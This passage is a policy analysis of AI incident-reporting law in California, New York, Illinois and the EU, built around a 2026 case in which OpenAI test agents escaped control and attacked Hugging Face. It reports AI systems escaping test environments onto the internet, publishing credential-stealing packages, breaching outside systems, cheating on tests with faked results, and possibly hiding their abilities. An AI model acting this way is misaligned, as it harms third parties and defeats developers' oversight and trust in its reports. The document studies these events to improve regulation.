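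At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena wrote that the answer was "far from clear". Their caution seems better justified, because Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, which considerably changed the evidence on deception. Cal OES may still be right because of the condition on catastrophic risk, but that depends on how one reads a vague phrase that no court has yet interpreted in this setting.

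A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law by saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, because the state doesn't need a frontier safety report each time someone steals an AI company employee's password. At Hugging Face, however, AI models carried out the attack, and their developer had lost control of them. A law can require reports of such cases without covering ordinary cybercrime.

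### Incidents at other companies

KQED also describes a test from April 2026 in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a closed environment and report back. The model did, but it also continued to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. The exception for evaluations would be hard to apply here because the test was designed to elicit an escape, but not everything the model did afterward. Even without the exception, the incident would have been reportable only if the model had also deceived Anthropic.

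In July, KQED listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers that had not revealed a containment failure. By September, according to Mission Local, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. SB 53 did not cover those cases either. Meta's silence in July was therefore poor evidence that it had nothing to disclose, and the same caution applies to Google's silence.

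OpenAI had other incidents. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Reuters later linked the company to agents that hijacked a German website the same month. Another incident, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal. These cases suggest that voluntary disclosure of the Hugging Face incident was not typical, and they are consistent with California's allegation that OpenAI had made public only about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

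### The European definition

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Whether the AI Act obliged it to is uncertain. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

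- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition covers more than California's in some ways. A single death could qualify even if the developer had not lost control of the model. But it relies mainly on harm, and it fits frontier models badly. European lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. They added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition.

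The Institute for Law & AI thinks only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. But "property" seems to mean physical objects in this context, and the agents did not physically damage anything, so on a literal reading the incident does not count as serious.

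The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and the Code contains similar wording. This could mean only attacks *on* a model, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that it also includes attacks *by* a model, partly because the Commission's examples include a model that copies out its own weights. The Code's reporting provisions also cover serious breaches that result directly or indirectly from a model's involvement. OpenAI has signed the Code, but neither the Code nor the guidelines bind a court.

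A second dispute is whether the duty covers unreleased models. The Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and the unreleased model behind most of the attack was not intended for public release. The Commission has a better argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released while the incident was under way but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. If Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, OpenAI also had to include relevant information about the unreleased model. An attack that involved only unreleased models might not have to be reported at all.

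The institute's broad reading is persuasive because a regulator cannot supervise dangers it does not know about. But a company has to accept several contestable steps of reasoning before it concludes that it must report. OpenAI apparently did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. Europe may have learned about the Hugging Face incident mainly because OpenAI was willing to disclose it.

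### Better triggers

California's government has accepted that its definition is too narrow. On 18 September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how the law could include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The administration gave the Hugging Face attack as its example, TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, call for wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The agency that prepared them consulted Cal OES, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Legislature,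 which returns on 7 December, would have to pass any change.

#### Failed safeguards

The most useful change would be to require a report when an important safeguard fails, whether or not anyone is harmed. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a list of observable events: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model evading its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident would qualify as both an evasion of controls and a cyberattack. Nobody would have to decide whether the agents were deceptive or how much they had raised the risk of catastrophe.

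Some of these terms still need limits. A coding agent that ignores an instruction not to edit a file has arguably got round a control. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and in one case a model produced a screenshot of a fake app instead of updating the real one. If every such case were reportable, officials would receive many trivial reports. A better rule might cover only controls that keep a model isolated, restrict its access to sensitive systems or allow people to monitor it.

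The institute would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training. The wider scope matters because better algorithms will probably make it possible to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The institute would require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

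#### Surprise

Arnold and Llerena suggest that reporting should depend on which information would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An unexpected event, for example, is worth reporting even if all the safeguards work, because it suggests that the developer does not understand its model as well as it thought.

It is hard to prove that a result surprised a developer, because the developer can always claim afterwards that it expected something similar. The Legislature could reduce this problem by making developers record their predictions before important tests. If a developer predicted that a model would complete between 40 and 55 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and the model completed 85 per cent, the developer would have to report the result. A developer could still make its predictions uselessly wide, but officials who saw a prediction of between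 10 and 90 per cent would at least know how uncertain the developer was.

#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an attempted escape that the last safeguard stopped. Aviation has long collected reports of this kind. The institute would require developers to report near misses, along with other events that they consider important for public safety, public health or national security. Because the test for these other events depends on the developer's own opinion, a company would not have to guess how a court might classify them. But if a company did not report an event, the state would struggle to prove that the company had considered it important.

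In the EU, the institute would include near misses among reportable incidents if they indicate a material increase in systemic risk. This test is close to the Californian one that the institute criticises as too uncertain. Companies would find it easier to follow a list of examples, such as an escape attempt that defeated all but one layer of protection.

#### A short notice, then a full report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to file a report that could fit on half a page. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers send a brief notice first when writing a detailed report would interfere with responding to the incident. The developer would send a fuller account after dealing with the incident, or when officials requested one.

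The 48-hour recommendation would work well for the notice. OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers by 21 July, so if the definition had covered the incident, it would have had to notify Cal OES by 23 July instead of 5 August, the current deadline. Two days is too little time to explain reliably why hundreds of agents behaved as they did, and a company that has to do so might neglect stopping them. Arnold and Llerena think that many incidents, including ones like this, allow a relaxed timetable, while a small number need an immediate response from the police or others.

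The full report should contain what outsiders most needed to know in July. Arnold and Llerena, drawing partly on questions from Stephen Casper, list several useful points:

- how difficult it was to escape the test environment, and whether the prompts or rewards had encouraged the behaviour;
- how the models' safeguards differed from those on public versions;
- how long the developer took to detect the incident, regain control and warn the people affected;
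- whether there had been earlier warning signs;
- when and how the developer intended to resume testing.

The question about earlier warnings is especially important here because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the outside researchers looked only at June and July.

#### Rulemaking

Any list of incidents will become outdated. The institute would let Cal OES add categories by regulation, while Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow authority to refine the rules. They note that some events may become less important to report once people understand them well, so an agency should be able to remove categories too.

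Nobody currently has to revisit the definition of "critical safety incident". The Department of Technology's annual review of SB 53's definitions does not include it, as the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* shows. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to the California State Assembly's analyses of the bill, but the final law contains no such power.

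Some people would worry that broad rulemaking power could turn a reporting law into a more intrusive one. The Legislature could let Cal OES decide only which events developers must report and what the reports contain, and require it to consult the public before each change. This would let California respond to a new kind of incident within months without giving Cal OES authority over how developers build their models.

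### The risk of over-reporting

Broader triggers have drawbacks. If developers report every odd result, officials may miss the important ones. Companies may also test less thoroughly if each discovery creates legal work or unwelcome publicity. Ziosi and her co-authors list the triage of incident information (deciding what needs attention first) among the choices California still has to make.

The number of reports seems manageable if the categories are reasonably precise. The 80 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators give a rough sense of scale. If five developers each reported that many in a year, Cal OES would receive about 400 reports, or eight a week. A small team could read short notices at that rate and request full reports on a few of them. But it might not keep up if loosely defined categories brought in thousands of reports about models cheating on tests.

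A broad reporting trigger can help officials identify more serious incidents than a narrow one, even if minor reports distract them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten serious incidents happen in a year. Under a narrow trigger, developers report one of them, and officials recognise its importance. Under a broad trigger, developers report nine, along with hundreds of minor incidents, and officials recognise only half of the nine. They still identify 4.5 on average instead of one. In this example, the broad trigger does worse only if officials recognise fewer than one in nine of the serious incidents reported to them.

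This calculation counts only what officials notice, and leaves out the cost to companies and any testing they abandon. Two measures could limit the effect on testing. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the most careful testers don't attract the most criticism. The Institute for Law & AI suggests an EU safe harbour that would protect companies from sanctions when they report. Full protection would go too far if it excused a company that had ignored obvious warnings, but a more limited version could protect the act of reporting while leaving the company responsible for the conduct that caused the incident. The EU's Code already goes partway by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

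Developers could report minor incidents in a quarterly list and reserve the 48-hour notice for escapes, attacks on outsiders and stolen weights. Urgent reports would then be rare enough for officials to take each one seriously.

### Harm-based triggers and sudden progress

If capabilities grow smoothly, small harms are likely to come before large ones. A trigger set at a low level of harm can then give a useful warning. Suppose the worst AI-caused financial loss triples with each generation of models, and a new generation arrives every four months. The losses, in millions of dollars, might be:

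10 → 30 → 90 → 270 → 810 → 2,430

A law that required reports of losses of $10 million or more would alert officials 20 months before the $2.43 billion disaster. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for financial damage above $1 billion, so even under smooth progress, its harm-based categories would produce no report until the disaster itself. SB 53 does better with physical harm if the developer has lost control of the model, because one injury would be enough to require a report.

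Suppose progress is sudden and the loss jumps from $10 million to $2.43 billion. The lower threshold would give officials four months' notice instead of 20. If the $2.43 billion incident were the first to cause harm, no harm-based trigger would give notice, however low the threshold. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would help the state respond after the disaster but not prevent it.

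Failed safeguards and near misses can provide a warning because developers usually run new models internally before anyone else uses them. The first sign that a model has become much better at hacking may be its escape from a test. The Hugging Face incident was a valuable warning because it showed what the agents could do while the damage was still limited. Under the present definition, the state cannot be sure of receiving a report until a worse incident occurs.

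These triggers would miss a model that conceals its abilities from its developer, or one whose first escape is already catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI therefore also wants developers to send California quarterly risk reports, and to update them within 24 hours whenever a risk substantially exceeds the last reported level. A developer would then have to report a sudden jump in hacking ability even if the model had never tried to escape. This requirement would work only if the earlier report described the risk precisely enough for the developer and the state to tell that it had changed.

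## What disclosure costs

Wider incident triggers, redlines and more detailed reports on internal use would all make SB 53 more informative, but would also give developers more work. Companies this rich will probably hardly notice the paperwork, as supporters of disclosure laws usually argue, but that argument is weaker for the work of checking what the companies write. Disclosure duties could also lead to weaker testing or the loss of a stronger law, and estimates of hours worked don't include those effects.

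### Hours and money

The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register that its abandoned rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split equally, that would be 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five, which is about half of one employee's working year. At an assumed $250 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost $250,000. That is 0.05 per cent of $500 million, the revenue above which SB 53's main duties apply.

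The department did not show how it reached 5,000 hours, and some companies would have needed more. A company that sent an incomplete answer would have had 14 days to correct it and seven days to answer any further questions. A company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

California has no comparable figure for SB 53. The Legislature's fiscal analyses estimated the bill's cost to the state but not to developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight lawyers, analysts and other staff. The department said it could not do the work without extra money. The committee also reported a $2.5 million estimate for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed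 in the same bill but unrelated to disclosure.

Even the state's cost figures are for an earlier version of the bill than the one California passed. When the committee wrote its analysis in August 2025, the bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General and required audits from 2030. Legislators then redirected the reports to Cal OES and dropped the audits. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated the old figures in September and added none for Cal OES.

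Eight more positions would make little difference to Cal OES's finances. The Governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Most of that money goes to grants and disaster funding, and an agency that does that work may find it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models than to pay them.

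SB 53's sponsors called its demands on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic, which supported the bill, agreed that it would formalise existing practice. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They called quarterly summaries of internal-use risk unnecessary, opposed a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

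The fine is less alarming than it sounds in the letter, because $1 million is only the maximum. But the trade groups' concern about clerical mistakes is reasonable. The state would lose little by letting a company correct a wrong release date without penalty, as long as the grace period did not apply to a missing incident report.

Suppose, as a deliberately high guess, that a developer employs 20 people to work only on SB 53, at $500,000 each. The $10 million total is 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. The smaller company would certainly notice the expense, but SB 53's sponsors say that developers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars training frontier models. The result in the earlier regret table also held when the cost of disclosure was ten times higher.

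Disclosure rules can also favour large companies over small ones. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring little more than basic facts about each model from smaller frontier developers. The trade groups objected that a small company can build a dangerous model, and quoted a warning from California's working group against thresholds based on developer size. Both objections are fair, but no revenue threshold can satisfy both, because raising it spares more small companies but leaves the state knowing less about what they build.

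### The price of checking

It is easy to design a cheap disclosure rule if nobody checks what companies report. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, compares disclosure with registration, licensing and audits. It accepts that disclosure is the simplest of these, because an agency can make companies collect the information, and legislators can agree that the public should know about a technology without agreeing on whether to restrict it. But it warns that *effective* disclosure may be neither cheap nor easy. Guha and colleagues are not hostile to disclosure, as Cuéllar is one of them and they recommend reporting of adverse events.

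One argument, based on earlier research, is that disclosure works best when the recipient can understand, act on and verify the information. Financial disclosure meets these conditions fairly well. Analysts interpret companies' accounts, investors can sell their shares, and shareholders can sue over false statements. Disclosure under SB 53 meets them much less well. Researchers and groups such as the Midas Project read developers' frameworks, but they cannot sue a developer for breaking one, and most people affected by a frontier model have no shares to sell or subscription to cancel.

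Food labels, which Casper and colleagues used as their model for process regulation, are a less encouraging precedent. Shoppers can't tell whether a label is true just by reading it, and Guha and her co-authors point out that American regulators cut back their random checks. In 1994, federal auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

The federal government has also had trouble disclosing its own use of AI. A team of about 30 Stanford students needed more than a year to compile an early inventory of how agencies used it. In 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to publish such inventories, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition because it did not classify the technology as AI. This experience applies only partly to frontier AI, since a handful of developers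 with a few models each are much easier to survey than hundreds of agencies. Still, the inventories were unreliable even though the agencies had no obvious commercial reason to hide anything.

Better verification costs both the state and companies money. The state would need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and companies would have to give them records and answer their questions. Guha et al. add that a law requiring a lot of manual work at every release could delay updates that fix faults. SB 53 reduces this risk by requiring a report only for new or substantially modified models. A law that required testing after every small change would be harder to justify.

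### Several laws at once

A developer that sells its models throughout the US will soon have to satisfy reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. How much work this adds depends on whether one document can serve all three states. Suppose the first report takes 1,000 hours and adapting it for each further state takes 100. Three states would then take 1,200 hours. If each state required its own tests and definitions, the total could be 3,000. With 20 states, the totals would be 2,900 hours for an adapted report and 20,000 for separate ones.

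So far, the states' laws have been similar enough to limit the cost of complying with all of them. They share SB 53's threshold and its definition of a critical safety incident, and a developer could meet all three deadlines by working to the shortest. Their differences, such as New York's ownership statements and Illinois's audits, mostly add duties rather than create conflicting ones. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

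Aligning New York's RAISE Act with California's SB 53 weakened some of its provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two in September 2025, when the New York bill was awaiting the governor's decision. At that point, the bill protected whistleblowers, including contractors, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law has no whistleblower provisions, and its maximum fines are a tenth as high, which brings them down to California's level. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a duty to publish transparency reports, which its original bill lacked.

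The other way to avoid a patchwork is a single federal law. President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to override the state laws, or a court would have to find that they conflict with existing federal law or the Constitution. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Illinois still enacted the strictest of the three state laws seven months after the order, and in November California's agencies were recommending broadening SB 53.

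Many people on both sides of the debate would still prefer federal rules. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, wants a federal AI safety institute with power to regulate reinforcement learning. Anthropic also preferred federal legislation but supported SB 53 because, it said, AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Waiting for Congress seems unnecessary for disclosure duties. If Congress later adopts a similar standard, developers can reuse most of their work. If it adopts a weaker one and overrides the states, the public loses the information state laws required, and the states lose the chance to require more.

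### Trade secrets and security

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 also worried about what the reports would reveal, and argued that without "ironclad safeguards" a transparency law could make people less safe. Cal OES will hold summaries of the dangers that several leading developers see in their unreleased models, and these summaries would interest foreign governments and criminals. The groups also objected to making developers justify their redactions and would have preferred a plain exemption for confidential information.

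Some of this danger is real, but California's working group had already sensibly suggested that developers can publish general information about risks, especially those that other models have demonstrated, but should handle details of a specific vulnerability carefully and first warn the people who can fix it. SB 53 requires summaries, which can stay within those limits, and does not require developers to disclose model weights or source code.

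Guha and her co-authors mention that secrets can also leak through public records requests. Companies and financial analysts use the federal Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents that rivals have sent to the government. SB 53 prevents this by exempting the reports from California's public records law. The Commerce Department's rule would have gone further, because the Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing confidential information of this kind unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

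A plain exemption would create a worse problem, because a company could delete an embarrassing test result, call it proprietary, and never explain why. SB 53 at least makes the company justify its redactions and keep the original text. SB 1047 was better on this point because it would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. California could adopt that provision without requiring companies to publish anything more.

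### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people or companies to speak. Courts are most tolerant when a law requires a business to state plain facts about its own services. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that clients might still have to pay costs.

California has had setbacks in two more recent cases. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court covering California kept an injunction against a law that made online businesses assess and report how their services might harm children. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court found that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories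 such as hate speech.

These rulings concerned online platforms, but a frontier developer could use them against parts of SB 53. The date of an incident is a fact, but whether a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths is a controversial judgement. A developer could argue that the state has no more right to demand its opinion on catastrophic risk than to demand a platform's opinion on hate speech.

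The state would reply that the earlier laws pressed companies to take positions on what other people say and read. SB 53 deals mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The difference is substantial, though it might not persuade every judge. Incident reports look safest because they mostly describe events. Legislators who fear a challenge have another reason to ask for test scores, dates and lists of safeguards instead of general statements about risk.

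### The reward for knowing less

In discussing internal-use reports, Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may skip assessments they would have to disclose. The same concern applies wherever disclosure depends on a test that the company chooses to run.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and would save the developer $3 million on average by revealing faults early. Without a disclosure duty, the developer gains $2 million by running it. Now suppose the developer must publish the result, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will be alarming, and an alarming result would cost $15 million in lost sales and legal fees. The expected gain becomes:

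3 − 1 − (0.2 × 15) = −1

Running the test would now lose the developer $1 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. The disclosure duty would then have prevented the developer from producing the information the duty was meant to reveal. If the developer had promised the test in its safety framework, it could be fined for skipping it, but even if the state were certain to catch the omission, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would only match the average loss from running the test.

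These numbers are invented, and developers have other reasons to test their models. They want to avoid accidents, their customers ask questions, and many of their employees care about safety. The example still shows why a duty to disclose works better alongside a duty to test. If every large developer had to run certain assessments, none could gain by skipping them. But the law would then do more than require disclosure. Guha and her co-authors observe that a requirement to calculate and publish particular measurements can work as an internal audit. The legislature would have to decide which tests matter, keep the list current and pay someone to check, so the law would not be as cheap as one that only required disclosure.

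Developers face a similar penalty for being candid. The California Assembly's privacy committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the documents companies publish about their models vary widely in detail, which can create the false impression that some models are safer than others. A developer that describes ten worrying test results may look more dangerous than one that ran the same tests and described only two.

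OpenAI's experience suggests that partial disclosure is risky when investigators can find the rest. The company reported the July incident but still faced demands for records from members of Congress and a lawsuit from California, which accuses it of keeping most of its incidents from the public. Other companies could also take this as a reason to say less, although OpenAI is a poor example of a company punished for full disclosure.

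A law can reduce the disadvantage of being honest by requiring the same honesty from everyone. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53, saying that without it, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. As one of the more open developers, Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to publish as much as it does, but the argument is still sound. It depends, however, on rules specific enough to make the reports comparable, and SB 53 lacks them.

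### False reassurance

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection also applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing-power threshold and requires less of the developers above it.

People may also assume that somebody has checked a document if the law requires companies to publish it. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Someone who saw a safety framework on a company's website would have no reason to suspect that the responsible legislators were so unsure about compliance.

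Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers had to reveal a conflict of interest. Some advisers then felt freer to give biased advice, while the people they advised felt awkward about rejecting it and so made worse decisions. A safety report is quite different from a conversation with an adviser, so the experiments are weak evidence about AI companies. But a developer could plausibly treat a risk as dealt with once the report mentions it.

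Each report could open with a sentence stating that no public body has verified its contents. This would cost nothing and could help a little. Readers might stop noticing the warning, as they have with cookie notices on European websites, but journalists and legislators would at least find it harder to mistake publication for official approval.

### SB 1047 and the July incident

Critics of Newsom's veto of SB 1047 think California is already worse off for choosing disclosure. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and the later disclosure law, SB 53, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047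 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years.

Newsom's office replied that this criticism ignored SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, another California member of Congress, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047.

Wiener had an interest in being right, because he was running for Congress and had made AI safety a large part of his record. His claim also combines two questions, whether OpenAI would have had to report the incident and whether the law would have prevented it.

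On reporting, he is probably right that SB 1047 would have given the state a better chance. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The state would not have had to prove deception, but it would still have had to show the increase in risk, which was also the hardest condition to satisfy under SB 53. In the earlier example, removing the other two conditions would raise the chance that the incident was reportable from 19 to 30 per cent. It would also have remained unclear whether the unreleased model was large enough for the law to cover.

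It is more doubtful that such rules would have prevented the attack. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but that ability is useful only to a company that knows something is wrong. Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Annual audits might have uncovered weak monitoring, particularly as OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but they could easily have missed the software flaw that let the agents out.

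The threat of penalties might have mattered more. According to the Assembly's privacy committee, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model if the model caused certain harms, including theft and property damage, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. A court would have had to decide whether stealing the answers to a test counted as one of these harms. Still, a company facing a possible fine that large has a much better reason to secure a test environment than one that only has to describe its precautions.

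SB 53's yearly review of definitions does not cover "critical safety incident," the definition that failed in July, so the governor's office is only partly right that the law can keep up.

### Substitute or first step

Guha and her co-authors warn that disclosure can be politically palatable without acting directly on the problem. Legislators can tell voters they have dealt with it, and companies can tell legislators that they already comply. The Assembly's privacy committee recorded that SB 53 lost several of its stronger provisions on its way through the Legislature. To satisfy opponents, its supporters gave up independent audits, protection for contractors, public reports on internal use and a maximum fine of $10 million.

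That history does not prove that disclosure displaced stronger rules. Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, so the realistic alternative to a weak SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law at all. Illinois is better evidence that disclosure can make stricter rules easier to pass. It adopted California's and New York's duties and added an annual audit. Developers already knew the text, so they had less reason to call the whole scheme unworkable.

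Supporters can also point to the reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 and Newsom had vetoed it, but after the incident both OpenAI and Newsom wanted a stronger SB 53. Information about a real failure seems to have persuaded them when two years of warnings had not.

SB 53 contributed little to that, because the public learned of the attack from the victim and from a company that Cal OES thought had no duty to report it. The episode supports the idea that people demand more protection when they know what has gone wrong. It also shows that the political argument for disclosure depends heavily on whether the law requires reports of the right events. A law that led companies to publish reassuring frameworks every year but didn't require them to report such incidents would make stricter rules harder to pass.

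## What disclosure laws have done in other industries

The United States has used disclosure to protect the public since at least 1906, when Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act. Between 1996 and 2005, the federal government alone adopted 133 measures requiring companies or public bodies to disclose specific facts about their performance, according to a count reported in The American Prospect. Researchers have measured the effects of only a small share of such laws. Of the laws studied, some worked, some changed very little, and at least one probably harmed people it was meant to help.

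### From publication to safer behaviour

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared 15 American disclosure policies and three international ones. They began as sceptics but decided that some of the policies clearly worked, while others were expensive failures. To find out why, they traced each policy through the same series of steps, all of which must happen for the policy to work. A company publishes information it used to keep private. Users of the information, such as customers, investors or neighbours, notice it, understand it and change what they do. The company sees the change and responds, ideally by reducing the risk.

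A policy can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Their example is a nutrition label that persuades shoppers to buy cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which leaves them no less likely to get heart disease. A frontier developer could similarly respond to a disclosure law by improving its scores on the tests it reports while neglecting dangers that nobody has asked about.

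People are most likely to use information that helps them get something they want, reaches them while they are making a decision, and is easy to understand. Since 1983, federal rules have required American employers to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals in the workplace. One study found that workers understood only about 60 per cent of the information on the sheets. Fung and colleagues add that many workers found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use different chemicals. Safety documents for frontier models are at least as technical as these data sheets.

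Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure usually fails. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) had blamed the politics behind such laws, the incentives of the companies that carry them out and, above all, people's limited ability to use the information they receive. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to decide which problems need meaningful regulation and then work out what would help. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a critical review of the book, objects that they ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work.

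Their criticism is most convincing for ordinary consumers, who click past pages of fine print. It has less force against SB 53, because the researchers, journalists and officials who read safety frameworks will finish a long technical document. For these readers, disclosure is more likely to fail at the next step, when they try to act on what they have read.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

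In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window. The first grades appeared in January 1998.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, treated the change as a natural experiment. They combined inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 with data on hospital admissions throughout California. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, so Jin and Leslie could also compare restaurants that had to display their grades with restaurants that could choose. They reported three main effects:

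- Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than they would have with a B, although revenue had not depended on hygiene scores before.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

The fall in illness made the study famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates over adoption and found that officials and commentators had cited the earlier study in 61 per cent of them.

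Ho and his co-authors originally hoped to build on the result. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much that even a 20 per cent fall would be hard to detect. They wondered why Los Angeles had been different, so they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009 and reports of illness for 1990 to 2015.

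The longer records showed that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history shortly before the grades began, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles, but by about 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found an equally large apparent effect.

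Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. Illness fell more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but they acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. The rest of Southern California is the better comparison because it had the same outbreak. The grades may still have helped, since this comparison would hide the benefit if, for instance, restaurant chains also cleaned up their kitchens in neighbouring counties.

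Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, but their work indirectly weakens the finding on scores. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that scores rose because kitchens were cleaner, rather than because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a restaurant's business. It is now uncertain whether fewer people got sick. The revenue finding does not depend on the illness data, so there is still good evidence that customers noticed the grades and acted on them.

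### Hospitals, factories, mines and stolen data

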